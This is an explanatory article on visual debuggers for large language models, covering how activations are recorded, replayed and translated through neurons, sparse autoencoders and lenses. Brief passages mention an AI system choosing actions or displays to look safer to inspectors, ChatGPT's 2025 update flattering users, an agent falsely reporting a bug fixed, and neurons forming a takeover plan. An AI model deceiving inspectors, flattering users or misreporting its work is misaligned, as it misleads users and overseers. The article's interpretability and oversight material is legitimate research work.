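# Visual Debuggers for Large AI Models: Displaying and Forecasting the Internal State

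## What a large model's internal state is and what a debugger for it must do

A visual debugger for an AI model is a program that records the numbers inside the model while it runs, translates them into something a person can read, and displays the result. Programmers have used debuggers for decades to find out why ordinary software went wrong. People who build or check large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots and coding agents, have the same need but much less information to work with. A more ambitious debugger would also forecast what the model will do next.

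### From text to a score for the next token

Nearly all large language models use a design called the transformer, which works on tokens. These are whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. A small separate program splits the text into tokens before the model starts. The model then looks up a list of numbers for each token in a table. This list is the starting value of the residual stream, which the rest of the model reads from and adds to. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) reports that Gaperon, a fairly small model, has 32 layers and uses 4,096 numbers per token.

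Each layer does two things. Its attention heads bring in information from the lists of earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward network works on each token's list separately. Both add their results to the list. In the notation of *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), slightly simplified, the state of one token after layer ℓ is

$$h^{(\ell)} = h^{(\ell-1)} + a^{(\ell)} + m^{(\ell)}$$

where *a* is the contribution of the attention heads and *m* that of the feed-forward network. Written out over all the layers, the final state is the starting list plus every addition along the way. That is very convenient for anyone hunting a fault, because the end result splits into contributions and each one has a known place of origin.

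After the last layer, one more matrix turns the list into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Only the scores at the last position determine the next token. Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so the last position is the only one with access to the whole text. The software converts the scores into probabilities, draws a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this loop thousands of times for a long answer.

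The newest models depart from the plain sum. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, uses "attention residuals". According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) announcement, these retrieve selectively from earlier layers, whereas the older design accumulates everything uniformly. *Delta Attention Residuals* (2026) explains that in the original version of attention residuals, the weighted mixture replaces the running total, which resets at the boundaries between blocks of layers, so the continuous stream is lost there. DeepSeek V4 has a wider residual path instead, according to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*. A debugger built for one unbroken sum from bottom to top will need changes before it works on either model.

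### Weights, activations, stored context and what lies outside

A model's weights, or parameters, are numbers that are set in training and stay fixed while the model answers. Its activations are the numbers it computes from a particular text, fresh for every token. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) lists 80 layers with 28,672 feed-forward neurons each for Llama-3.1-70B, a Meta model with about 70 billion weights. That is about 2.3 million neuron values per token. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card lists 2.8 trillion weights, of which 104 billion are active for any one token, and 93 layers that each handle a list of 7,168 numbers. One such list per layer comes to 666,624 numbers per token, or about 700 billion over the model's full context of 1,048,576 tokens, not counting the values computed inside the layers.

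Stored context is what the model keeps from earlier tokens so that it need not compute them again. In ordinary attention this store grows with the text, one entry per token per layer. Kimi K3 works this way in only 24 of its 93 layers. The other 69 use Kimi Delta Attention, which keeps a memory *W* of fixed size and revises it at every token. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) gives the rule:

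$$W_i = W_{i-1}D_i + \beta_i \, r_i \otimes \kappa_i$$

Here κ is a key, a kind of address, computed from the new token. *D* fades different parts of the old memory at different rates. *r* is the gap between the new token's value and the value the faded memory already returns for that key, and β sets how strongly to write the correction. Each token writes over the same memory, and a debugger cannot count on reconstructing an earlier version from a later one, so it has to copy the memory as the model runs.

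Internal state, then, means activations plus stored context. It excludes the weights and everything that reaches the model from outside. Moonshot AI's model card gives an example in which a user asks for three random numbers. The model lists five in its reasoning and answers with the first three, and the user then asks for the other two. The model should name 215 and 222, but this works only if the calling program sends the earlier reasoning back as text, since nothing else in the new request contains those numbers. Moonshot AI warns that output quality may become highly unstable if the program leaves the reasoning out. In that case, someone who looked only at activations in the second turn would find no trace of the missing numbers and no hint of why they were missing.

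Agents add more places where a fault can occur. *AgentStepper* (Hutter and Pradel, 2026) divides a software development agent into the language model, the tools it calls, and the agent program that passes messages between them. The program sends the model a prompt, runs the tool that the model's reply calls for, and puts the tool's output into the next prompt. A typical run repeats this cycle dozens of times, and average run length ranges from 23,000 to 1.2 million tokens depending on the agent. If such an agent wrongly reports that a bug is fixed, the cause may be in the weights, in the activations of one bad step, in a message that the program dropped, or in a test tool that returned a stale result. Diagnosing a fault in the weights or activations requires interpretability research, the study of how networks compute their outputs, while diagnosing a dropped message or a stale result requires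 only a good log.

### What an ordinary debugger does

GDB, the standard debugger for C and related languages, has four main functions according to Ubuntu's manual page: start the program, stop it on specified conditions, examine what has happened, and change things to try a correction. Most of these functions carry over to a language model with some adjustment.

The software that runs a model can pause it between any two layers for as long as anyone likes. Choosing where to pause is harder. Beck, Gehring and colleagues (2026) observe in *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* that developers rarely go through a program step by step; they set breakpoints at the lines that interest them and inspect the program there. A thousand-token answer from Kimi K3 has 93,000 places to stop between layers, so a model debugger needs breakpoints that depend on content. For example, it could stop when the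 output of a probe (a simple classifier that reads one property from an activation) passes a threshold, or before the agent deletes a file.

A programmer using GDB can step forward into a function or over it. A model debugger could likewise step by one attention head, layer, token or agent action. To step backwards, a debugger that has recorded a transformer's run can look up the earlier states. It doesn't have to infer them from a later state, as Beck and colleagues train language models to do for Python programs.

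A call stack is of little use for debugging a transformer. In GDB, the backtrace command prints the chain of function calls that led to the current point, which is often the quickest way to find the cause of a crash. A transformer sends every token through the same layers in the same order, so its call stack would be nearly identical for a right answer and a wrong one. Users instead want a record of which earlier tokens and internal features pushed an output up or down, and by how much. This record has to be computed using approximations, whereas GDB can read the call stack directly.

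The last operation is edit and continue. eCosCentric's *Debugging with GDB* describes changing variables in a stopped program and then letting it continue. The counterpart in a model is steering, which means changing an activation and letting the remaining layers run. This is probably the most valuable operation, because it lets users test a guess about a cause by experiment. But unlike a change to one variable in a program, a change to an activation can disturb several properties at once, or put the model in a state that no real text would produce.

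### Numbers without names

All of this assumes that the person at the screen can tell what the numbers mean. To display a variable, GDB needs its location in memory and its type. Both come from debug information written on request by the compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions. Without that information, Red Hat's *GDB* guide says, GDB "can only be of very limited use". A debugger for a language model always faces a similar limitation, because it has the exact location of every number (layer 40, token 212, entry 3,007) but no record of what the number means.

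Olah's 2022 note *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* compares a neural network to a compiled program. The weights correspond to the program, the activations to its memory, and a single neuron or a direction in activation space to a variable. A statement like y = x + 5 means nothing to a reader who does not know what x and y are, so people who reverse engineer a compiled program must work out what each memory location represents from how the program uses it. They must also decide where one variable ends and the next begins, which is often simple in ordinary programs because most bytes hold a single thing. In networks, a neuron sometimes stands for one recognisable property, but Olah judged that many neurons could not be read in that way.

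A network is even harder to understand than a compiled program, whose source code contained names chosen by a programmer. *The Urgency of Interpretability* (Amodei, 2025) describes generative AI as grown more than built, so a network has no such source code to recover. Whether the units a network uses always correspond to human concepts is an open question.

People have confused being able to see a model's numbers with understanding them. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US president and then the UK Parliament that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page accompanying the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, recounts that researchers at the leading laboratories who study the inside of these models flatly rejected this claim. Full access to the numbers is still an advantage, because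 it allows unlimited experiments on an exact copy of the model, which no biologist has ever been able to do with a brain. Olah also points out that people eventually understand compiled operating systems, which are enormous too, though he expects understanding networks to be at least as hard.

### Three futures, and why running the model is not enough

"What will the model do next?" can mean three different things, and a tool may be good at one and useless at the others.

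A forecast can cover the rest of the current answer. The weights and the text so far are fixed, and only the random draw of each token is undetermined. A debugger might forecast that the model is about to refuse, or that its proof will fail.

Forecasting can mean predicting behaviour over very many uses. The weights are still fixed but the inputs vary, and the forecast is a rate, such as how often the model will give dangerous medical advice over a million conversations. Ordinary testing is poor at detecting rare events. If something happens once in a million conversations, ten thousand tests have about a 99% chance of missing it.

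It can also mean the model after further training, when the weights have changed. OpenAI failed to foresee the effects of such a change in April 2025, when an update to ChatGPT made it flatter its users extravagantly and urge them to act on impulse. Eric Ho of the interpretability company Goodfire writes in *On Optimism for Interpretability* (2025) that OpenAI's expert testers had felt before the release that something was off, but the company could not trace that feeling to a change inside the model and learned of the problem from users.

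A debugger can forecast the rest of the present answer by copying the model's state and letting the copy run on. Doing this once gives a rollout, which is one complete sampled continuation, and doing it fifty times gives a fair idea of the likely endings. No forecast of the next state could be more exact, since the copy runs the same computation that produces it. But a rollout doesn't explain the answer. It may show that the model is going to state a wrong date without showing which of its billions of numbers made the difference, or whether a slightly different question would have gone the same way. Each rollout covers only one input, so Olah's argument about ordinary programs applies here. He argues that nobody understands a program by tabulating its outputs, because the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with their length. Programmers can understand a program because its code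 is a compact description that covers all of the inputs.

Nobody can run the model on conversations that have not happened, or with weights that do not exist yet. Forecasting its behavior in those cases requires either small-scale trials or some understanding of the mechanism. For the present answer, rollouts are the baseline, and a forecast read from the internal state is worth building only if it needs less compute, is available earlier or is more informative than a handful of rollouts.

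### Early calls for such tools

People wanted to inspect the internal workings of AI systems before large models existed. In *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (2013), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, argued for transparency because a wrong decision in such systems often cannot be corrected afterwards. A forum post of the same name summarised the common view among engineers that testing a system from the outside gives some confidence, that being able to inspect it allows further checks, and that many of AI's most useful methods are among its least transparent. In "Groundwork for AGI Safety Engineering", MIRI (2014) called for new tools to make AI systems easier to inspect, because understanding when and why programs work would support stronger guarantees. This was one item in a long list, and MIRI said that its own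 work would focus mostly on the mathematics of idealised agents. The essay also warned that a system might choose its actions to look safer to its inspectors than it is, which is still a danger for the whole project.

In *The System Model and the User Model*, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) argued that chatbots should have dashboards for ordinary users, just as cars have fuel gauges and ovens have thermometers. They proposed two main displays, one for the network's model of itself (such as whether it is writing fiction or fact) and one for its model of the user. They illustrated the second with Portuguese, where a speaker usually has to pick a gender for the person addressed. ChatGPT used masculine forms to a woman who was asking what to wear, and switched to feminine forms once she mentioned a dress. An internal value had presumably changed, and a gauge could have shown it. Viégas and Wattenberg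 called the proposal tentative and untested, and said they had found no specific evidence of either model in any large system.

In Goodfire's 2025 essay, Ho asked for developer tools equivalent to stack traces and a debugger's view of runtime variables, which could trace bad behaviour back to parts of the model and sets of training data. Ho also wanted tools that could explain a single faulty rollout. According to Ho, the methods available at the time dealt only with aggregate behaviour.

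### How to judge a finished tool

The first requirement is faithfulness, because a display can be plausible but wrong. The basic check is to suppress a feature to which the display attributes an answer and see whether the answer changes as the display implies. MIRI's old worry makes this check more pressing, because a system trying to pass inspection would produce a reassuring display. The tool should also show how much of the internal state its translation leaves out, so that users can tell whether a blank area means that nothing happened there or that the tool could not read it.

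Few evaluations directly measure whether people find more faults with a debugger than without it. Hutter and Pradel did so for their agent debugger, which works on prompts and tool calls rather than the model's internals. Twelve participants either used it or read the raw logs with a tool of their choice. The share of bugs found was 60% with the debugger and 17% without it. Reported frustration was also lower with the debugger, at 2.4 compared with 5.4 on a seven-point scale, but scores on understanding what the agent had done were similar, at 67% and 64%. Twelve people are too few to settle much, but the difference between these results is a good reason to count faults found rather than rely on how clear or pleasant a display seems.

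Forecasts need a separate test. The tool should record a probability before the outcome is known, and over many cases, events it rates at 10% should happen about 10% of the time. Its forecasts must also score better than simpler methods, such as sampling a few rollouts or carefully reading the text so far.

It also matters how much a debugger slows the model down and how much labour it takes to keep working. Hutter and Pradel could attach theirs to three existing agents by changing about 40 lines of code in each. Tools that reach inside the model must keep up with faster changes. Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3 on July 27, 2026, and by November 4 it had published a successor, K3.1 Pro, with a different attention mechanism in 24 of the 93 layers. Those layers attend to the entire preceding text in K3, but Raschka notes that in K3.1 Pro they attend to at most 2,048 selected positions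 for each query. A debugger built in August to show which passages those layers were using would have needed revision within about three months.

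## Recording a run so that it can be replayed

Recording begins with a hook, a function that the software calls whenever the model's computation reaches a chosen point. *The Hook System*, part of the manual for the interpretability library TransformerLens, explains that the library adds named steps to the model that pass their input on unchanged. A user can attach a function to any of these steps to copy the activations, which records them, or to overwrite them, which steers the model. One command runs the model on a text and returns the activations at every named point, and a filter limits the copy to the points the user wants.

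The residual stream after each layer is usually the best thing to record first. In a standard transformer, each layer gets all its input from this stream, so a debugger that saves it for every token can later compute any single layer's attention patterns and neuron values without running the layers below. A probe that predicts a refusal may need only the last token, but tracing a wrong answer to a word 3,000 tokens earlier requires the activations at that word too.

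### Libraries and the access they need

TransformerLens used to reimplement every model it supported. Larson (2026), in *TransformerLens 3.0*, explains that this made new models slow to add, and that any difference from the original code was a possible bug. Since April 2026 the library has wrapped the original code instead, and it now supports 48 architectures and 9,000 models. It also no longer adjusts the weights by default when loading a model. Those adjustments don't affect the model's predictions, but they do change its internal values, so a recording made under the old defaults doesn't match, entry by entry, a recording from the unadjusted model.

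*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) presents nnsight, which inserts a user's ordinary code for PyTorch, a common neural network library, into a model's run. In the paper's example, setting three neurons of Llama-3.1-8B to a high value makes the model produce "lie" instead of "truth". With one extra setting, a user can run the same experiment on the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a shared service that keeps large open models loaded.

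Both libraries normally run models through Hugging Face Transformers, which is much slower than vLLM and SGLang, engines for serving models to many users at once. *vLLM-Lens*, a plugin that records from inside vLLM, was 8 times as fast as Transformers and 45 times as fast as TransformerLens when its developers generated 1,000 answers with a 30-billion-parameter model and recorded one layer. Recording slowed vLLM by about 20%. The developers ran this test on the cluster for which they had tuned the plugin. vLLM-Lens handles only the residual stream, while Neuronpedia's interp-engine, which also builds on vLLM, gives access to more of the model's internals. *Introducing* (Lin, 2026) lists 34 standard hook points that work across architectures, including models with several residual streams. Lin's team compared interp-engine's outputs with those of other tools on more than 50 models and found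 errors in some of the other tools, so checking an important recording against a second library is worthwhile.

Fast inference engines make it harder to record activations and match them to their tokens, because they join tokens from unrelated conversations into one long list, cut long prompts into chunks and spread the weights over several GPUs. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes how the company recorded Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model, under these conditions. Its software quickly copies each activation to a spare area of GPU memory. A separate thread then moves the copy to the computer's main memory, and another sorts the activations by conversation and token position before writing them to disk. The model can keep running during the disk writes. Goodfire chose to record at a point where the GPUs have just combined their partial results,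 since a copy taken elsewhere might hold only a slice of the activation.

All these tools must run on the machine that holds the weights. Anyone can download an open model, but 70 billion weights at two bytes each take up 140 GB of GPU memory. Hosted services keep the weights on their own machines, so users don't need that much memory. NDIF runs users' own experiments, while Neuronpedia offers ready-made functions, such as steering and feature search, through a web page or a programming interface. Neuronpedia supports a number of open models, including Llama 3.3 70B.

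Outsiders cannot record the internal state of a closed model such as Claude. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues note that commercial interfaces don't provide activations, although companies could offer nnsight on their own servers without releasing weights. Anthropic's researchers have an internal tool for this called Garçon. Outsiders can still log prompts, replies and tool calls, and can ask the same question many times. They can also run a closed model's transcript through an open model, but the activations then belong to the open model and may explain little about why the closed model wrote what it did.

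### How much to store

Consider a model with 70 billion parameters, 80 layers and a residual stream 8,192 numbers wide. At two bytes per number, one copy of the stream after every layer takes

$$80 \times 8{,}192 \times 2 = 1{,}310{,}720 \text{ bytes per token}$$

or about 1.3 MB. A transcript of 10,000 tokens takes 13 GB. Each layer also has 28,672 feed-forward neurons (often called MLP neurons), and storing those adds another 4.6 MB per token.

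| What the debugger keeps | Per token | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Token numbers only | 4 bytes | 40 KB |
| Residual stream, one layer | 16 KB | 164 MB |
| 50 strongest features in each layer | 24 KB | 240 MB |
| Residual stream, all 80 layers | 1.3 MB | 13 GB |
| Residual stream and MLP neurons | 5.9 MB | 59 GB |

The row for features assumes six bytes for each one, four for its number in the dictionary and two for its strength.

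Storing everything preserves the numbers the model actually computed. Investigators can analyze them years later with methods that didn't exist at the time of the run, even if the model is gone. The storage required is manageable for a few dozen important runs but impractical for a busy service. At a billion tokens a day, the residual stream alone would fill 1.3 petabytes daily. Even Goodfire's recording of a single layer, over three billion tokens, took up about 33 TB after compression.

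A summary, such as the strongest features or the output of a few probes, is small enough to keep for every conversation. It suits continuous monitoring, where people know in advance what they are looking for. But the debugger can't recover anything the summary left out, which may well include the evidence needed to diagnose an unforeseen fault.

The policy that uses the least storage is to keep only the tokens and run the model over them again when somebody has a question. The record is about 330,000 times smaller than the full residual stream, and the user can choose the hooks afterwards. Recomputing is also much faster than the original run, because a model writes one token at a time but can read a finished text many tokens at once, a step called prefill. Goodfire generated the text first and recorded activations in a later prefill at 14,000 tokens per second on eight GPUs. At that rate,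 10,000 tokens take less than a second. Running forward from the first token also rebuilds the fixed-size memory that Kimi K3 overwrites as it goes.

For anyone who holds the weights, storing only the tokens is the sensible default, with full recordings reserved for serious incidents. Replaying a run from its tokens works only if the exact version of the weights has been kept and the second run matches the first.

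### Why a replay can differ from the original

A debugger can replay a run by feeding the recorded tokens back in, or by having the model regenerate the answer from the original prompt. Regenerating is more fragile, because one changed token can alter everything after it.

The obvious source of variation between runs is the random draw of each token. Software can repeat the draws if it saves the seed, the starting value of the random number generator. Setting the temperature to zero removes the draw, so the model always takes the highest-scoring token. Neither method is enough to make a run repeatable on an ordinary server. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025), Horace He reports asking Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model gave 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times.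 All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens and first differed at the next, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

The differences come from rounding. A computer keeps only a limited number of digits after each addition, so the order of a sum affects the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. The small GPU programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, split their sums differently depending on the size of the batch, the group of requests that the server processes together. A user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people were using the server at that moment. Many engineers blamed the parallel parts of a GPU for finishing in an unpredictable order, but Horace He showed that this doesn't explain the differences in language models, since repeating the same matrix multiplication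 1,000 times gives the same bits.

Thinking Machines Lab fixed this with kernels that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test with the smaller Qwen3-8B, generating 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds on standard vLLM, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds with a better attention kernel.

Hardware can also change a model's output. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran models at temperature zero on two types of GPU, with two or four GPUs and three batch sizes. For one small reasoning model, accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the 12 combinations, and the length of an answer typically varied by about 9,000 tokens. Reasoning models often give two candidate tokens almost the same probability,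 so a tiny numerical error can swap their order. In one case the probabilities were 46.65% and 46.64%. Computing with 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones removed nearly all of the variation, but was slower and used more memory.

Feeding the recorded tokens back in prevents such swaps from changing the text, but the activations can still differ slightly. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of replay. It compared the next-token scores from an engine writing an answer, bit by bit, with those from a separate engine running prefill over the finished text. With Llama-3.1-8B, standard vLLM matched at 53 of 384 positions and its batch-invariant mode matched at all of them. With Gemma 3 4B, the same mode matched at only 5 or 192 positions, depending on the attention kernel. Many of these mismatches are probably too small to notice on a screen, but a user who needs exact replay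 has to test it on the particular model.

Rounding has larger effects in mixture-of-experts models such as Kimi K3, where a router in each layer sends every token to a few of many small networks, called experts. If two experts have nearly equal scores, an error in the last digit can send the token to a different one. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, generated answers with Qwen3-30B-A3B in SGLang and ran the same text through a training engine. About 10% of the routing decisions changed, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer. Using two different engines is a harsh test, but a debugger that recomputes activations in a research library faces much the same situation. Ma and colleagues then recorded which experts the model chose and forced the same choices in the second run. This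 halved the gap between the two sets of token probabilities, leaving it nearly as small as in a similar model without experts. With 48 layers and 8 experts per token, the record takes only 384 bytes per token at one byte per choice.

Making a run exactly replayable slows the engine much less than it did in 2025. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) keeps the fast kernels and fixes only the few settings that would otherwise change with the batch. It takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as a standard engine, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the engines' built-in deterministic modes. All 512 answers sampled from Llama-3.1-70B with saved seeds replayed bit for bit in different batches. The guarantee holds only for the same model, hardware arrangement and settings, so the recording must include all of these. *LLM-42* (2026) proposes making only selected requests repeatable, so that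 the rest are not slowed. *Detent* reports that this can be slower than making every request repeatable, although it seems ideal for a debugger. In tests using requests from a dataset of chat conversations, sent at 12 to 18 per second, the median request took 15 to 20% longer under the paper's own version of LLM-42 than under Detent, even with just 2% of requests selected.

Most readings don't require a replay that matches the original run bit for bit. An exact match matters when a probe's output is close to its threshold or when two tokens had nearly equal probability. To check a replay with little overhead, the debugger can save the probability of each chosen token during the original run, plus full activations at a few scattered positions. If the replayed values differ from these by more than rounding would explain, the user knows not to trust the replay.

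### Recording agents

The case for storing tokens is stronger for long agent runs. The highest average run length that Hutter and Pradel reported was 1.2 million tokens. For a run of that length, storing the residual stream of the 70-billion-parameter model would take 1.6 TB, while storing the token numbers would take less than 5 MB.

The debugger has to save the token IDs, because saving only the text can lose information. A model may write a word as two tokens where the tokenizer would produce one, which shifts every later position in the replay. *T1* (2026), which trains agents to work in a computer terminal, keeps the tokens the model produced instead of re-tokenizing the text. *Miles v0.1* (2026), a training system, records token IDs, their probabilities and the chosen experts together across a whole multi-turn episode. Agent programs also shorten or rewrite the history between calls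 to the model, so the recording needs the exact input of every call.

These recordings can go wrong without any error message. *LEGO-RL* (2026) reports that an early version of its training system for coding agents matched each token with its neighbour's experts. Replaying those choices gave worse results on every measure than replaying none, and only a direct comparison with the experts the model chose for itself exposed the misalignment. Another fault saved some routing decisions as zeros. More decisions were lost as the run got longer, until the record held only 24% of them.

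Tools and their environment need a separate record. To reconstruct the model's activations, the debugger feeds back each tool's saved output without running the tool again. It is much harder to find out what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, or to forecast by sampling repeatedly from a recorded point, because both require a copy of the files, databases and installed programs as they were before the action. A debugger can restore those from a snapshot, but it can't restore a web page that has since changed or the mood of a person who answered an email. It should also block outgoing messages and payments during such experiments, or a replay could send the same email or pay the same bill twice.

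## Translating activations into features, words and sentences

To translate recorded activations, a debugger can list the neurons or learned features that were active, rank the words that an activation makes the model more likely to produce, or generate a few sentences of description. Neurons and features suit a user who wants to trace a cause, because each is a definite quantity that the user can switch off. Word lists take so little computing that a debugger can produce them for every token of a transcript. Sentences are the easiest to read, but they often contain invented details.

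### Neurons and superposition

A debugger can display neuron values without an extra tool because the model already computes them. Each neuron in a feed-forward network adds its own fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation, so the neuron values account for everything that network contributes. Neurons can be hard to name, however, because some of them, called polysemantic neurons, respond to unrelated inputs. In Inception v1, an early image model, a single neuron fired both for cat faces and for the fronts of cars. A neuron in a small language model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

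The usual explanation has been superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. For example, a layer with two neurons can represent three features by giving each a direction in the plane, 120 degrees from the other two. When one feature is active at strength 1, a reading along its own direction gives 1 and a reading along either of the others gives −0.5, which the network can remove by ignoring negative values. When two features are active together at that strength, they interfere, and each reads only 0.5. This works well if features rarely occur together, as with HTTP requests and Korean text. A layer with thousands of dimensions has room for far more directions that barely overlap, but then most neurons take part in many features.

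### Sparse autoencoders and their disappointments

Researchers train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to undo this packing. An encoder turns the activation *h* into a long list of feature strengths *f*, and a decoder adds up the corresponding directions to rebuild the activation:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = W_d f + b_d$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero. In the standard version, training minimises

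$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second penalises the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to zero. λ sets the balance between the two terms. Designers also fix the length of each decoder direction, because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking *f* and lengthening the directions. Some newer versions replace the penalty with a fixed limit on the number of active features. For a residual stream 8,192 numbers wide, a dictionary of 65,536 features needs about 1.1 billion weights per layer.

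Training produces numbered features without names, so a person or another language model has to read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and guess what they have in common. These guesses were often too neat. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a guide on the blog Astral Codex Ten, recounts that a feature labelled "God" might activate on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or on text with no logical connection to the label. Different teams that mapped the same model also got different results. Other researchers trained SAEs on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, and concluded that the usual aggregate scores often cannot show whether an SAE has found anything the model learned.

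Simpler methods have also outperformed SAEs on practical tasks. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that linear probes on raw activations detected harmful requests better than probes on SAE features, especially for kinds of request absent from the training data. The team then made SAE research a lower priority. On AxBench, a benchmark with material hosted on Neuronpedia, even simple baselines steered models better than SAEs did.

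These comparisons cover only part of what a debugger needs. A probe suits users who know which property to look for and have labelled examples of it, while an SAE can reveal properties that nobody thought to look for. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) still describes SAEs as valuable and presents a new version that works with averages over a conversational turn. Neuronpedia lists SAEs for recent open models such as Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, so many users will not have to train their own.

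### The late-2026 case for single neurons

In an October 2026 essay, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, who had helped propose superposition as the explanation for polysemantic neurons, argued that the field had misread the evidence. *I Can See Everything*, by thezvi, quotes the essay at length. Many neurons can have negative as well as positive activations, and the two sides, called poles, may need separate names. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about nine in ten poles serve a single main purpose, though many also respond to a few closely related things. About 7% serve two related purposes, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained.

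Cammarata explains that the odd mixtures grew outwards from a single concept. One neuron that detected "iy" later detected "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another fired mostly on "pr" but also on some encoded web addresses and some Bengali. When Cammarata decoded the addresses, they contained "pr" words too. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that Cammarata now considers the cat-and-car neuron a detector of V shapes. It also fires for V-shaped flames and fox faces, while round shapes push its activation in the opposite direction. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, Cammarata revised the essay on October 30 to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape.

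Progress since 2023 looks larger than it is because the old and new figures come from different tests. In 2023, Cammarata interpreted only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons. The 2023 figure counted neurons for which a short explanation by GPT-4 captured more than half of the variation in activation, which is a stricter test than having one main meaning. thezvi rightly warns against comparing the old figure directly with the new ones.

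According to IBTimes UK, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. He also described a problem that better labels would not solve. In his example, reported by Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects could form part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks, and someone who had named both neurons correctly would still miss the plan.

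Other work from 2026 supports using neurons, though it doesn't show that each has one meaning. Anthropic researchers reported in November that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. If so, readers can usually tell from the surrounding text which meaning applies. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that feed-forward neurons are as sparse as SAE features, so an explanation built from neurons need not be longer. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that many features of transcoders, SAE-like networks that imitate a feed-forward network, are essentially neurons.

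For the feed-forward networks, a debugger should probably start with neurons and add an SAE only if the neurons prove unreadable. Labels are becoming easier to find. In November 2026, Neuronpedia announced 8.6 million neurons from nine models on its blog, *The Residual Stream*, along with 1.3 million explanations from its users. A model's residual stream has no neurons of its own, so reading it requires an SAE, a lens or a description in sentences.

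### The logit lens and the Jacobian lens

Every language model already contains a translator from activations to words, namely the step after its last layer *L* that produces the next-token probabilities:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h^{(L)})\big)$$

Here norm rescales the activation, *W<sub>U</sub>* is the matrix that scores the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. In a standard transformer, the final state is a running sum that can be split at any layer ℓ:

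$$h^{(L)} = h^{(\ell)} + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L}\big(a^{(k)} + m^{(k)}\big)$$

The logit lens drops the sum and applies the model's last step directly to the activation in layer ℓ. It needs no training, and it works well in late layers, where little of the sum is left. In earlier layers, the model stores information in different coordinates from the final layer, and the highest-scoring words are mostly noise.

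Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for this change of coordinates with the Jacobian lens, which Anthropic published in July. A Jacobian is a table of slopes. It gives the amount by which each number in an output changes when each number in an input changes slightly. Here the input is the activation of token *t* in layer ℓ, and the output is the final state at the same token or a later one, *t′*:

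$$\Delta h^{(L)}_{t'} \approx \frac{\partial h^{(L)}_{t'}}{\partial h^{(\ell)}_{t}}\,\Delta h^{(\ell)}_{t}$$

The lens uses the average of these tables over many texts and positions:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h^{(L)}_{t'}}{\partial h^{(\ell)}_{t}}\right]$$

$$\mathrm{lens}(h^{(\ell)}) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell\,h^{(\ell)})\big)$$

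The result is a ranked list of words that the activation, on average, makes the model more likely to output. If *J* is the identity matrix, which leaves the activation unchanged, the formula gives the logit lens.

Gurnee and colleagues averaged the slopes over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each. The slopes from a single prompt reflect both an activation's general tendency to make the model say a word and how the model uses the activation in that particular prompt. In a question about legs, for instance, more "spider" in the activation may raise the score of "8". Few other prompts would connect the two, so the effect should largely disappear from the average, while the tendency to say "spider" remains.

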